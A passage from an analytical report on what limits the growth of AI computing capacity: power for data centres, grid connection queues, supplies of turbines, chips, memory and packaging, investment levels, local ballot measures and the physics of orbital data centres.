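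Individual sites may soon grow more slowly. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks sites by IT power, the power available to the computing hardware. A whole site usually needs 1.2 to 1.4 times as much because of cooling and other losses. In November 2026 the largest sites were the one Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana (1,037 MW), xAI's Colossus 2 in Tennessee (946 MW), and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas (824 MW).

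The largest site on the list of planned projects is Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, which Epoch AI expects to reach 2.263 GW in the second quarter of 2028. If the power capacity of the world's largest site doubled every ten months, the record would be between 3.5 and 4 GW by then. But Epoch AI lists only projects already under construction, so a site not yet started could still be larger than Fairwater in 2028. Epoch AI also expects about a fifth of its estimates to be wrong by a factor of more than 1.4.

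### From empty land to a working site

Epoch AI's *AI data centers* finds that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. To time construction, the researchers look for land clearing in satellite images and permits, then for the first sign that the site is drawing power, and finally for the date when its total power passes one gigawatt. They assume that crews need 150 days after a building's roof is finished to fit out the interior, install the racks and connect the network. If cooling or power equipment is still missing after that, they wait for evidence of it before counting the building as operational.

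Connecting the site to the grid can take much longer. Works in Progress' *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* describes the process in the United States. The grid operator first simulates the network at peak demand with the new project added, to see whether any line or substation would overload. It then quotes the developer a price for the necessary upgrades. If the developer accepts, the project gets a second study, on the physical connection, and a second quote. The local utility starts building the upgrades only after the developer signs an agreement.

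For power plants, the median time from first requesting a grid connection to signing an agreement was 34 months for agreements signed in 2023. The whole process took a median of 55 months in 2023, up from less than 20 months in 2005. Data centres join a separate queue with a similar process, so these figures are only a rough guide to their waits. But if construction took its usual 24 months and the connection took 55 months, a developer who started both on the same day would have a finished building without full power for 31 months.

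Developers also need equipment that many other customers want. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that supplies of gas turbines and transformers, which change the voltage of electricity, have tightened over the past year. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70 per cent in 2025. In February 2025, GE Vernova, the leading American manufacturer, already had a backlog of roughly ten years, according to Mother Jones (2025). A new buyer would not necessarily wait that long, because customers book some deliveries far ahead, but the rise in orders since then must have lengthened the queue. Powell (2026) adds that demand from data centres has increased both the cost of building gas plants and their lead times.

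Turbine manufacturers have been slow to expand. In Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, the researcher Lennart Heim explains that their market had been flat for ten years before AI companies began asking for several times as many machines. A software company can take on ten times as many users at short notice, but a turbine maker has to build another factory, and will lose money on it if the boom ends early.

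Data centres also have to wait for permits. The IEA finds that the growing number of proposals is straining planning and regulatory systems, which delays both approvals and grid connections.

### A long queue is not the same as a shortage

Grid queues make the demand for power look larger than it is. In October 2025, data centres with a combined demand of 143.5 GW were waiting to connect to ERCOT, the grid that serves most of Texas. ERCOT's record demand from all customers was 85.9 GW. But many requests are speculative, and some developers apply in several places for a single project. Works in Progress reports that developers have withdrawn 72 per cent of all connection requests made since 2000. If Texan data centres withdrew at that rate, about 40 GW would remain, almost half of ERCOT's record demand.

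A queue delays one site but may not reduce how much computing capacity the world builds, because the developer can move to another region or another project can take its place. A shortage of turbines or power plants is harder to work around. If one company pays extra to get a turbine early, another waits longer, and the total supply stays the same until manufacturers produce more. Live Science's *Computing power is no longer the AI bottleneck* quotes the finance researcher Juan Arismendi-Zambrano, who thinks today's problem is more about local bottlenecks than a worldwide lack of electricity.

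However, queues can cause real shortages, because new power plants have to wait too. PJM, the largest American grid, stretches from Chicago to New Jersey and North Carolina. In 2025 its electricity suppliers paid $14.7 billion at auction for generating capacity, up from $2.2 billion a year earlier, and PJM still could not buy as much as it expected to need. Works in Progress estimates that the auction would have cost 63 per cent less if 30 per cent of the renewable projects stuck in PJM's queue for five years or more had been connected. ERCOT, which connects plants faster, forecasts a power shortage in the summer of 2028.

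Nuclear power will probably not fill the gap this decade. Data centre operators have signed conditional agreements for 45 GW from small modular reactors, up from 25 GW at the end of 2024, but most of these reactors use designs that no one has yet built commercially. The last two large American reactors, at Plant Vogtle in Georgia, took 15 years and cost $36.8 billion, according to Saxena's *As Electorate Rejects Terrestrial Data Centers, Satellite Industry Considers Space Compute* (2026).

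### Ways round the grid

xAI's first data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, set the pattern for avoiding the wait. When it opened in 2024, the grid could reportedly supply only 8 MW. xAI installed gas turbines with a capacity of 422 MW on the site, intending to switch to grid power once the utility had upgraded its lines and to keep the turbines for emergencies. Without them, the company would have had about 2 per cent as much power. Epoch AI estimates that the site had the equivalent of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips by September 2024, the most of any data centre in the world, and twice as many by the following February.

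Other developers have followed. Works in Progress reports that 62 per cent of data centres are considering off-grid power to open sooner or improve reliability. According to Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026), the largest proposals are for campuses of several gigawatts whose developers intend to build and run their own power supply. However, using satellite tracking, the IEA found that developers had started clearing land or building for only about a fifth of the American projects with on-site gas.

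On-site gas is an expensive way to make reliable power. An isolated site needs spare turbines because it can't draw on a grid's hundreds of other plants when one fails. AI computers also make demand swing repeatedly by more than half a site's rated capacity within a second. The IEA calculates that developers must build 30 to 70 per cent more generating capacity than the site uses, and many also need batteries to smooth the swings. A one-gigawatt site would need 1.3 to 1.7 GW of turbines, which makes the turbine shortage worse. The IEA expects 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas at data centres by 2030. If all of it ran at full capacity, it would cover between 28 and 51 per cent of the extra 53 GW, but the actual share would be lower because some turbines are kept as spares.

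Solar panels with batteries avoid the queue for turbines but take up much more land. If panels in a sunny region average 20 per cent of their maximum output, supplying a constant gigawatt requires 5 gigawatts of panels, covering roughly 100 square kilometres, and about 18 gigawatt-hours of batteries to get through the night. A run of cloudy days would still require backup power.

The cheapest alternative is to use the grid but switch off when it is under strain. Grid companies build for a peak that lasts a few hours a year, so much of their equipment is otherwise idle. Researchers at Duke University found that new users could draw nearly 100 GW from existing American plants if they cut their annual consumption by 0.5 per cent, the equivalent of shutting down completely for 44 hours. *Bridging the Gap* (Long and Lee, 2025), an analysis for Goldman Sachs, puts the spare capacity at 76 to 126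 GW for companies able to pause for a few hours at a time. Both estimates exceed the worldwide increase that the IEA expects by 2030.

These estimates are for the whole country, and a particular site may still be at the end of an overloaded line. The rules are also an obstacle. *Power Access for AI*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, explains that grid operators plan upgrades as if every customer drew full power at once, and that no scheme rewards big consumers for cutting back when power is scarce.

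The next table gives rough costs for a one-gigawatt site. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, a log of changes to its database, implies a capital cost of about $38 million per megawatt of IT power at both New Carlisle and Abilene. A one-gigawatt site with 833 MW of IT power, as in the earlier example, would cost about $32 billion, or $6.3 billion a year over an assumed five-year life. The other assumptions are $2,000 per kilowatt for gas plants, $1 per watt for installed solar panels and $150 per kilowatt-hour for batteries.

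| Way of powering the site | Equipment or concession needed | Rough cost | What determines the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for a full grid connection | Upgrades to lines and substations | $6.3 billion for each year that finished computers stand idle | The queue and the utility's construction work |
| On-site gas | 1.3–1.7 GW of turbines | $2.6–3.4 billion, plus fuel | Turbine deliveries and air-pollution permits |
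| Solar and batteries | 5 GW of panels, 18 GWh of batteries | About $7.7 billion, plus land and backup | Land, permits and construction |
| Flexible grid connection | Consent to cut power at peak times | About $30 million a year in lost computing time | The grid operator's rules |

In practice a developer would postpone buying chips for a site without power, so the first row overstates the waste. But the developer would still lose revenue and research time, which matter a great deal to companies that believe they are months from automating AI research.

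### Can companies simply pay more for power?

In March 2025, CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* described electricity as "the most acutely binding constraint" on American computing capacity. Long and Lee called power a critical bottleneck because AI's demand was growing faster than the grid, which takes a decade to develop. The heads of Nvidia, Meta and OpenAI have said similar things. But Epoch AI's December 2025 essay, *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?*, argues that power is less of a bottleneck than people think.

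Epoch AI's side of the dispute rests on the fact that paying a premium for power adds relatively little to a company's total costs. Suppose the one-gigawatt site paid 16 cents per kilowatt-hour, the average price for American households and more than large industrial users normally pay. Running constantly, it would spend $1.4 billion a year on electricity, on top of $6.3 billion for the site itself. Doubling the price of power would raise the total by 18 per cent. Few companies would leave $32 billion of computers switched off to avoid that increase. A guest on the energy podcast Volts said developers do not mind that their on-site generators are inefficient, because "they'll pay for it".

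Deliveries in 2026 provide some evidence for both sides. In June, Epoch AI projected that New Carlisle would have the equivalent of about 820,000 H100 chips by 21 June, but its log does not show the site reaching that level until 19 October, four months later. It projected about a million for Abilene by 1 November, and the log shows that increase on that date. The Abilene match is weak evidence of on-time delivery, because Epoch AI generates the log automatically and the entry may repeat the old projection rather than record a new observation. The projections are also Epoch AI's estimates, not promises by the companies. Its records do not give the reason for the delay at New Carlisle, which could have been chips or cooling instead of power.

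Colossus 2 was due to have about 1.1 million H100 equivalents by July. It had roughly that many by early November, judging from Epoch AI's estimate that a Huawei site with 81,000 H100 equivalents had 7 per cent of Colossus 2's capacity. Stargate, OpenAI's programme of huge data centres, has yet to face its hardest test. It had 0.3 GW in operation in April 2026, all in Abilene, and Epoch AI projected that it would have more than 9 GW by 2029.

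So far, the richest companies have obtained power roughly when Epoch AI expected, with delays of months. This supports Epoch AI's argument in the case of the leading developers. Because an Automated Coder or a Superhuman AI Researcher needs so little compute to run, a tight power market would delay them mainly by slowing the growth of compute for experiments and training.

Paying a premium helps the industry as a whole much less than it helps a single developer. A high price moves a developer up the queue for turbines at once, but it increases the number of turbines only after manufacturers have expanded. The IEA similarly thinks bottlenecks have made very fast growth less likely in the near term, but that investment in relieving them could allow growth after 2030 to exceed its projections. The flexible connections that Duke's researchers and Goldman Sachs describe could add capacity sooner,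 but they depend on regulators. *America May Not Need a Massive Energy Build-Out*, a Council on Foreign Relations blog post, also questions the consensus that the United States must expand its power system at great expense.

### Opposition from voters

Money has been less effective with voters. On 3 November 2026, the day of the American midterm elections, communities in ten states voted on 41 local measures about data centres. Voters chose new limits or requirements in every case except Harwood, North Dakota, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) cites an estimate by the campaign group Data Center Resistance that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigners by about 100 to 1. The group has an interest in making the gap look large, but the results would be striking even if the gap were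 much smaller.

Electricity prices explain some of the hostility. Fortune (2025) reported that data centres had added at least $15 a month to a typical household's bill in Ohio that summer, and 21 of the 41 votes took place in Ohio. xAI's workaround in Memphis also provoked opposition. Mother Jones traces the national opposition largely to Black-led groups there, which challenged the site's pollution and the lack of public oversight.

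The measures vary in scope and length. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists five Ohio towns that approved outright bans, including Granville and Piqua, and four that banned data centres using more than 25 MW. A one-gigawatt site would use 40 times that much power, so for a large AI developer the cap amounts to a ban. A Kansas measure imposes a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Other communities adopted pauses as short as 180 days to allow time to write rules.

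None of this is likely to reduce computing capacity much before 2028. State law often protects projects that are already approved, and a site due to open in 2027 is normally under construction by now. A developer who loses a vote can also try the next county, and forty towns are a tiny part of the country. The National Law Review reports that demand for data centres remains strong, and that sites with permits and power are becoming more valuable because new competitors will find it harder to open.

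Statewide restrictions would be more serious, because developers could not avoid them by moving a few kilometres. Oregon has paused certain permits for new and expanded data centres. A statewide proposal in Ohio failed to qualify for the 2026 ballot but may return, and Trapnell cites an October poll in which 71 per cent of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new construction. In a national survey by the news site Heatmap in August, 75 per cent of respondents opposed data centres in their own communities. If several states with cheap land and strong grids restricted construction, developers would have to build in less suitable places or abroad. Satellite companies already cite the November votes as a reason to put some computing in orbit.

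### China has more power but weaker chips

China is adding a large amount of generating capacity relative to AI's needs. *The Mirror Scarcity* (University of Washington, 2026) cites IEA figures showing that China had about 3,400 GW of capacity and added 370 GW in 2024. Much of the new capacity is solar and wind, which on average produce well below their maximum. Even at a quarter of the maximum, one year's additions would supply about 90 GW, more than all the world's data centres used in 2025. But most of this goes to China's other growing needs. David Fishman, an expert on Chinese electricity, told Fortune that the country's demand rises each year by more than Germany's annual consumption.

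Almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025 (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 170 MW of power and the computing capacity of about 81,000 H100 chips. The data centre in Abilene, Texas, gets about 2.6 times as much computing capacity from each megawatt. China can offset some of this difference by using more electricity, but it also has to make the additional chips. Epoch AI lists chip manufacturing as China's first bottleneck and weaker software as its second.

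## How fast can the supply of chips, memory and money grow?

A site with power also needs chips, and a few companies control most of the steps in making them. Production starts with lithography machines, which project circuit patterns onto discs of silicon called wafers. The most advanced chips need machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. RTÉ reports that only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, which can cost $300 million each.

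Chip factories, or fabs, use the machines to build circuits on each wafer, layer by layer. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, for companies such as Nvidia that design chips but own no fabs. Separate fabs make memory. An AI processor needs data faster than ordinary memory can deliver, so memory companies stack their chips into blocks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A packaging plant then joins processors and HBM into one unit, most often with a TSMC process called CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate). Finally, manufacturers such as Foxconn and Quanta assemble the tested units into servers and racks.

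The table shows how fast each step is growing. The lithography figures come from Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026), the wafer figure from Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026) and the memory figure from Hardwareluxx's *SK hynix weiter mit historischen Umsatz- und Gewinnrekorden* (2026). The packaging ranges combine industry estimates in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* and Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia, Chipmakers Face Higher Costs?* (2026). The figures for shipments of finished chips come from Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

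| Step | Main suppliers | Output or growth | Time needed to add capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | ASML | 44 machines in 2025, about 65 in 2026, about 85 planned for 2027 | 12–18 months for delivery |
| Wafer fabrication | TSMC | Capacity for its newest (2-nanometre) chips to more than double in 2027 | Under two years for another fab of an existing type; five to seven years for a new generation of chips |
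| Memory | SK hynix, Samsung, Micron | SK hynix expects to ship about 25% more DRAM, the type of memory in HBM, in the last quarter of 2026 than in the third | Similar to other fabs |
| Packaging | TSMC, then ASE, Amkor and Intel | 106,000–130,000 wafers a month in 2026, 200,000–227,000 in 2027 | Up to eight months for tools, plus any new building |
| Testing and assembly | Foxconn, Quanta and others | Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs, the AI chips it makes with Google, in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the second | About six months for an order of tens of thousands of chips |

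A new generation of chips has the longest lead time. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that it takes five to seven years to develop one, build the capacity and reach volume production. Adding capacity for an existing generation is much quicker. NOWnews' *台積電法說／魏哲家放話拿下全部生意* (2026) reports that TSMC decided to build another 3-nanometre fab in Tainan and expects production there in the first half of 2028, less than two years after the October announcement. The company has nearly 20 fabs and packaging plants under way. It used to build four or five at a time, according to SMM's *TSMC Q3 Profit Surges 69%, Beating Expectations Amid Rising AI Investment Concerns*.

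ASML's deliveries are a poor guide to how fast chip output will grow, because chipmakers add each year's machines to those they already have. ASML also sells upgrades for installed machines, and its next model, due in early 2027, will process 260 wafers an hour instead of 230. Even so, lithography could hold back the fabs now under construction. ASML (2026) announced in July that it would raise EUV capacity by 30 per cent in 2027 and was considering another 30 per cent for 2028, which would bring output to about 110 machines. By October, it expected its planned output for both years to fall short of demand. TSMC told investors in July that it foresaw no bottlenecks to its expansion, but one of its executives, quoted by Tom's Hardware, said its expected equipment needs had by then grown to 1.9 times the original estimate.

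### Memory is the tightest step

At the start of 2026, TSMC's management told investors that its own supply of wafers, not electricity, was the main bottleneck for AI, according to StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. By the autumn, suppliers' statements suggested that the bottleneck was memory. Mediafax's *Cererea pentru cipurile AI este de două ori mai mare decât oferta* (2026) reports that SK hynix, which has almost half of the HBM market, said demand was twice what it could deliver. Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029 as profit soars* (2026) quotes the company saying its DRAM and HBM are "effectively sold out" through 2029. SK hynix (2026) expects the memory shortage to last through 2030. A year earlier, it had expected HBM to stay scarce through 2027, according to Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix* (2025).

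Memory companies have a reason to talk about shortages, because worried customers sign longer contracts. "Sold out" also includes orders still under negotiation, and signed agreements cover a little over half of SK hynix's capacity for 2027 and 2028. Requests can also exaggerate demand, because they are not orders. In 2025, OpenAI asked for more than twice the world's HBM capacity, measured in wafers, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix's memory chips sold out through next year upon strong demand* (2025).

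Prices are better evidence. SK hynix's DRAM prices rose by more than a quarter between the second and third quarters of 2026, and the company kept 80 per cent of its revenue as operating profit. TSMC kept about 59 per cent, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). TSMC's margin may be lower partly because it prices more cautiously, since it is reportedly only now considering an increase of up to 20 per cent for CoWoS.

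Packaging is probably the next tightest step. Wei said in October that demand for CoWoS packaging still exceeded supply despite large increases every year. The figures in the table imply that capacity will rise by at least half in 2027 and perhaps double, but analysts cited in UDN's *台積電 CoWoS 產能擴產仍無法跟上 AI 需求* expect doubling to take two years, from 130,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 260,000 at the end of 2028. The same analysts expect companies outside TSMC to offer the equivalent of another 110,000 wafers a month by the end of 2028. TSMC's managers welcome this competition because extra packaging capacity helps them sell more wafers, according to StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026).

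Memory buyers have fewer alternatives. Heim told Scientific American that memory companies want to build more but lack clean-room space, the dust-free halls where chips are made. For now, AI companies can get more memory by outbidding phone and laptop makers, which raises the prices of phones and laptops. Taking supply from other buyers works only until they have little left, and that point may be near at TSMC. High-performance computing, the category that includes AI chips, brought in 66 per cent of TSMC's revenue in the second quarter of 2026, and phones brought in 22 per cent. If high-performance computing took over all of TSMC's other business at today's prices, its revenue would grow by only about half.

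The shortages have not stopped rapid growth so far. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Some of this growth came from better chip designs, which will continue to help. But as AI takes up most of the existing production lines, growth will depend more on how quickly companies can build new ones.

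### Why larger projects take longer

In a 2025 essay, Epoch AI argued that compute would soon grow more slowly because large projects have longer lead times. A laboratory can rent a few hundred chips within days, but to expand much further it has to wait for a new data centre, then a new power plant, and eventually a new fab.

| What the laboratory mainly waits for | Its investment in compute | Estimated lead time |
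|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Delivery of purchased chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About six months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a fab | $30 billion | About 2 years |
| A new leading-edge fab | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

The estimates imply that lead times grow by roughly a year with each tenfold increase in compute. Longer lead times slow growth because investors are unlikely to commit hundreds of billions of dollars at once. They prefer to pay for one expansion, see what the resulting products earn, and then decide on the next. If each expansion multiplies a laboratory's compute by 2.2, compute grows by 120 per cent a year when an expansion takes one year, 48 per cent when it takes two, and 30 per cent when it takes three.

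Epoch AI applied its argument to OpenAI, which then had over $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Allowing for longer lead times moved the date to around 2035. Epoch AI acknowledges that the effect could be half as large, and that companies can sometimes build much faster than usual. xAI finished its first Colossus data centre in 122 days. TSMC's schedule for its extra Tainan fab is also much shorter than the estimate of four to five years, though the company was repeating an existing design close to its other fabs.

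The slowdown had not appeared by late 2026. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI's spending on compute is tripling each year and Anthropic's is quadrupling. Some customers are also signing five-year contracts for memory, committing money well before they know what it will earn.

However, the leading laboratories have been able to increase their compute faster than the world's supply has grown because they started with a small share of it. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30 per cent of the world's AI compute in 2025. If their compute grew fourfold a year while the total grew 2.5-fold, their share would rise from a quarter to all of it in about three years. After that they could grow only as fast as the chip industry, and Epoch AI's argument about fabs would fully apply to them. In practice they would reach that limit sooner, because Google, Meta and others will not give up their own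 chips.

### The limits that Epoch AI estimated in 2024

In an older Epoch AI study, *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, Sevilla and colleagues (2024) examined whether the compute used in the largest training runs could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. They estimated the largest run that each of four constraints would allow. Power was the tightest constraint, limiting a run to 2 × 10^29 FLOP, and they concluded that a run of that size would probably be feasible by 2030.

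| Constraint | Largest run in 2030, as estimated in 2024 | How it looks in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 2 × 10^29 FLOP | Still demanding: about 11 GW for a 90-day run |
| Chips | 9 × 10^29 FLOP | Looser than estimated, unless memory holds production back |
| Data | About 2 × 10^30 FLOP | Uncertain, but less dependent on human text |
| Latency | About 3 × 10^31 FLOP | Still distant |

The largest runs of 2025 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so compute would have to grow 3.3-fold a year to reach 2 × 10^29 in 2030. The one-gigawatt site in the earlier example would do about 3.3 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days, so 61 such sites, using 61 GW, could complete the run in that time. If chips continue to do 40 per cent more computation per unit of energy each year, the power needed falls to about 11 GW by 2030, or half that with 8-bit numbers. The largest site planned for 2028 would have 2.3 GW, so a developer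 would probably have to link several sites. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reports a similar figure from an April 2025 Epoch AI paper, which projected that the leading AI supercomputer of 2030 would need 9 GW and cost $200 billion.

The 2024 chip estimate assumed that manufacturers could supply the equivalent of 100 million Nvidia H100 chips for training by 2030. According to The Decoder, the study already identified packaging and HBM as the main limits on production. Broadcom alone shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. If its shipments doubled each year, it would ship about 32 million a quarter by late 2030, so the estimate now looks too low. But if SK hynix is right about memory, output may not keep doubling.

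Data was the least certain of the four. The study projected that developers would run short of text in about five years, though images, video and audio could triple the supply of training data. Since then, developers have increasingly trained models on the models' own attempts at problems, which uses compute to produce new data. METR found no sign that data would significantly limit Anthropic over the next 12 months, but that does not rule out a shortage by 2030.

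Latency is the time signals take to pass between chips. Each training step has to wait for the previous one, so a run of fixed length can fit only a limited number of steps, however many chips it uses. The estimated limit from latency is 150 times higher than the limit from power, and faster networks could raise it further.

In a later report, *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI still expected compute, investment and energy use to keep growing exponentially until 2030. It listed a change in investors' mood, as well as shortages of chips and energy, among the most credible reasons for a slowdown.

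### How long can spending keep growing?

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on capital investment in 2025. After their first-quarter results in 2026, they planned to spend about $725 billion for the year, 77 per cent more, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. Some of this pays for warehouses and ordinary computing, but AI accounts for most of the growth.

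To recover an investment of $725 billion over five years with a 10 per cent return, the companies would have to earn about an extra $190 billion a year after paying for electricity and staff. If they spent 77 per cent more in 2027, that year's investment would require another $340 billion a year.

AI developers, who buy this computing capacity, face the same problem. CNBC reported in February 2026 that OpenAI was telling investors to expect total compute spending of about $600 billion by 2030, and revenue of more than $280 billion in that year. Epoch AI put OpenAI's compute spending at roughly $13 billion a year in mid-2025. If that tripled every year, the total would pass $600 billion early in 2029. OpenAI's plan therefore assumed that growth in compute spending would slow to perhaps 50 or 60 per cent a year. Even then, compute would cost about $240 billion in 2030, most of the projected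 revenue.

OpenAI's revenue was about $13 billion in 2025, so it would have to grow by about 85 per cent a year to reach $280 billion in 2030. OpenAI may be ahead of that schedule, since Axios reported in September 2026, from unnamed sources, that its annual revenue was close to $70 billion. Anthropic's compute bill is growing faster. Epoch AI puts it at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, or about $40 billion a year. If that rate quadruples again by late 2027, it will be about two and a half times Anthropic's summer 2026 revenue of $65 billion a year.

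Growth of 77 per cent a year could not last long even if every investment paid off. World output is roughly $120 trillion a year, and 5 per cent of that is $6 trillion. The time for the four companies' capital spending to reach this level is

log(6,000 ÷ 725) ÷ log(1.77) ≈ 3.7 years.

If world output also grows by 5 per cent a year in dollar terms, it would take about four years, until 2030. The four companies would then be investing $7.1 trillion a year. The world invests about a quarter of its output, so they would account for a fifth of all investment, including housing, roads and factories.

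The companies would struggle to fund this growth well before 2030. At the same rate, they would invest about $2.3 trillion in 2028, more than their combined 2025 revenue of about $1.6 trillion. Unless AI increased their profits enormously, they would have to borrow much of the money. Investors have balked at large sums before. When OpenAI's Sam Altman tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip manufacturers reacted with disbelief.

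Suppliers also limit what the money can buy. ASML plans to build 30 per cent more EUV machines next year. If spending rises much faster than production, some of the extra money just raises prices, as is already happening in memory. SK hynix's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was more than four times its revenue a year earlier, an increase far too large to have come from making more chips alone. If capital spending grew by 30 per cent a year after 2026, it would not reach 5 per cent of world output until about 2036.

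### A slump in investment or a crisis in Taiwan

Asianet Newsable reports that TSMC's shares reached a record on 5 October 2026 and then fell along with other AI stocks, as investors worried about the returns on AI spending. Nvidia's shares fell about 11 per cent from their record. SK hynix's finance chief acknowledged that large technology companies were looking more closely at what their projects would earn and when to build them. SK hynix's results later that month helped calm the market.

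A slump would leave existing chips in place, and lower prices would help any developer that still had cash. Cancelled factories would do longer-lasting damage. Heim says TSMC would go bankrupt if it built a factory without customers and used less than 80 per cent of its capacity, so it has good reason to cut its plans when demand looks doubtful. SK hynix also reserves the right to change the size and timing of its investments. Because factories take years to build, cancellations in 2027 would mean fewer chips in 2029, perhaps after demand had recovered.

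A war, blockade or major earthquake in Taiwan would affect supply much faster. Thirteen of TSMC's new plants are there, compared with five or six elsewhere. TSMC already makes advanced chips in Arizona, but it must fly the wafers to Taiwan because all its packaging capacity is there, according to TecnoAndroid's *TSMC CoWoS* (2026). A second Arizona fab, due to start volume production in the third quarter of 2027, will reduce this dependence only if the United States also has enough packaging capacity. TSMC plans to add some there, and the American chipmaker GlobalFoundries has agreed to supply one component of CoWoS from 2028. Chinese export restrictions could also disrupt supply, and Observer reports that TSMC is looking for equipment with fewer rare-earth components in case China imposes them.

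Rapid growth would make an interruption in supply especially damaging. If the stock of AI compute grows 2.5-fold a year, about 60 per cent of it is less than a year old. If deliveries stopped completely for a year, AI companies could keep using the chips they had, but the world would end the year with only 40 per cent of the compute it would otherwise have had. Damage to the fabs would prolong the shortage, since even TSMC needs well over a year to build and equip a new one.

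## Can data centres work in orbit?

An orbital data centre is a group of satellites that carry AI chips, run them on solar power and cool them by radiating heat into space. It would need the same scarce chips and memory as a data centre on Earth, but it would not need a grid connection or permission from local voters.

### Sunlight without nights

Most proposals use a dawn-dusk orbit, which passes near the poles and follows the line between day and night. Earth's bulge at the equator gradually turns the plane of this orbit, completing one full turn a year, so the satellite's solar panels keep facing the sun. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) estimates that a panel there produces three to five times as much energy as the same panel at a good site on Earth.

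Before any degradation, a solar panel in orbit collects 4.0 to 4.6 times as much energy as the same panel at a good site on the ground. Sunlight above the atmosphere delivers 1,361 watts per square metre, so a panel that receives it 95 per cent of the time gets an average of about 1,290. Manufacturers rate panels on the ground at 1,000 watts of sunlight per square metre, and Forethought assumes that panels at good sites average 28 to 32 per cent of their rated output. Radiation degrades cheap silicon cells in orbit by about 8 per cent a year, which lowers the average advantage over five years to between 3.3 and 3.8 times.

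Google's Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues (2025) give a higher figure, up to eight times, in *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*, the paper behind the company's orbital project, Suncatcher. But they compare the orbital panel with one at mid-latitudes, where there is less sun. A University of Virginia study, NSDPI's *Evaluating Space-Based Data Center Architectures* (2026), claims that about 95 per cent of solar energy is lost by the time it reaches Earth. That would give an orbital panel a 20-fold advantage, which is inconsistent with both other estimates. The 95 per cent may include the four-fifths of sunlight that panels fail to turn into electricity, but panels in orbit don't convert it either.

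Steady sunlight also removes most of the need for batteries. A satellite that passes through Earth's shadow needs extra panels to charge batteries while it is in the sun. Turyshev (2026), in *Orbital Data Centers*, a study from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, gives the required panel output as a multiple of the satellite's power use:

1 + (1 − f) ÷ (f × η)

Here f is the share of time in sunlight and η is the battery's efficiency. If its batteries return 90 per cent of the energy put in, a satellite in sunlight 60 per cent of the time must generate 1.74 times the power it uses while in sunlight. At 98 per cent sunlight, the multiple falls to 1.02.

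### How large a radiator does a satellite need?

On Earth, air or water carries heat away from chips. A satellite in a vacuum can lose heat only by radiating it, mostly as infrared light. The Stefan–Boltzmann law gives the power that a flat panel radiates from both faces:

P = 2 × ε × σ × A × T⁴

A is the panel's area in square metres, and T is its temperature in kelvin (degrees Celsius plus 273). The emissivity ε measures how well the surface radiates compared with a perfect radiator, and σ is a constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power.

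A satellite whose chips draw 175 kilowatts, slightly more than one of Nvidia's 72-chip racks, must radiate nearly all of that power as heat. At 20°C and an emissivity of 0.9, each square metre of panel radiates about 754 watts from its two sides, so the satellite needs 232 square metres of panel. At 60°C, each square metre radiates 1,257 watts and the satellite needs 139 square metres.

The radiator also absorbs heat from the sun and from Earth. The next table adds this heat, using Forethought's assumptions that the radiator's white paint absorbs 9 per cent of sunlight and that Earth fills a quarter of the view from one face.

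| Heat that the radiator absorbs | Area at 20°C | Area at 60°C |
|---|---|---|
| None | 232 m² | 139 m² |
| Infrared and reflected sunlight from Earth (about 62 W/m²) | 253 m² | 146 m² |
| The same, with one face also turned to the sun (about 184 W/m²) | 307 m² | 163 m² |

Even the largest of these radiators is much smaller than the satellite's solar array. Turyshev's figures imply about 1,000 square metres of solar panels for 175 kilowatts, and Forethought's figures for a Starlink-type array imply about 1,400.

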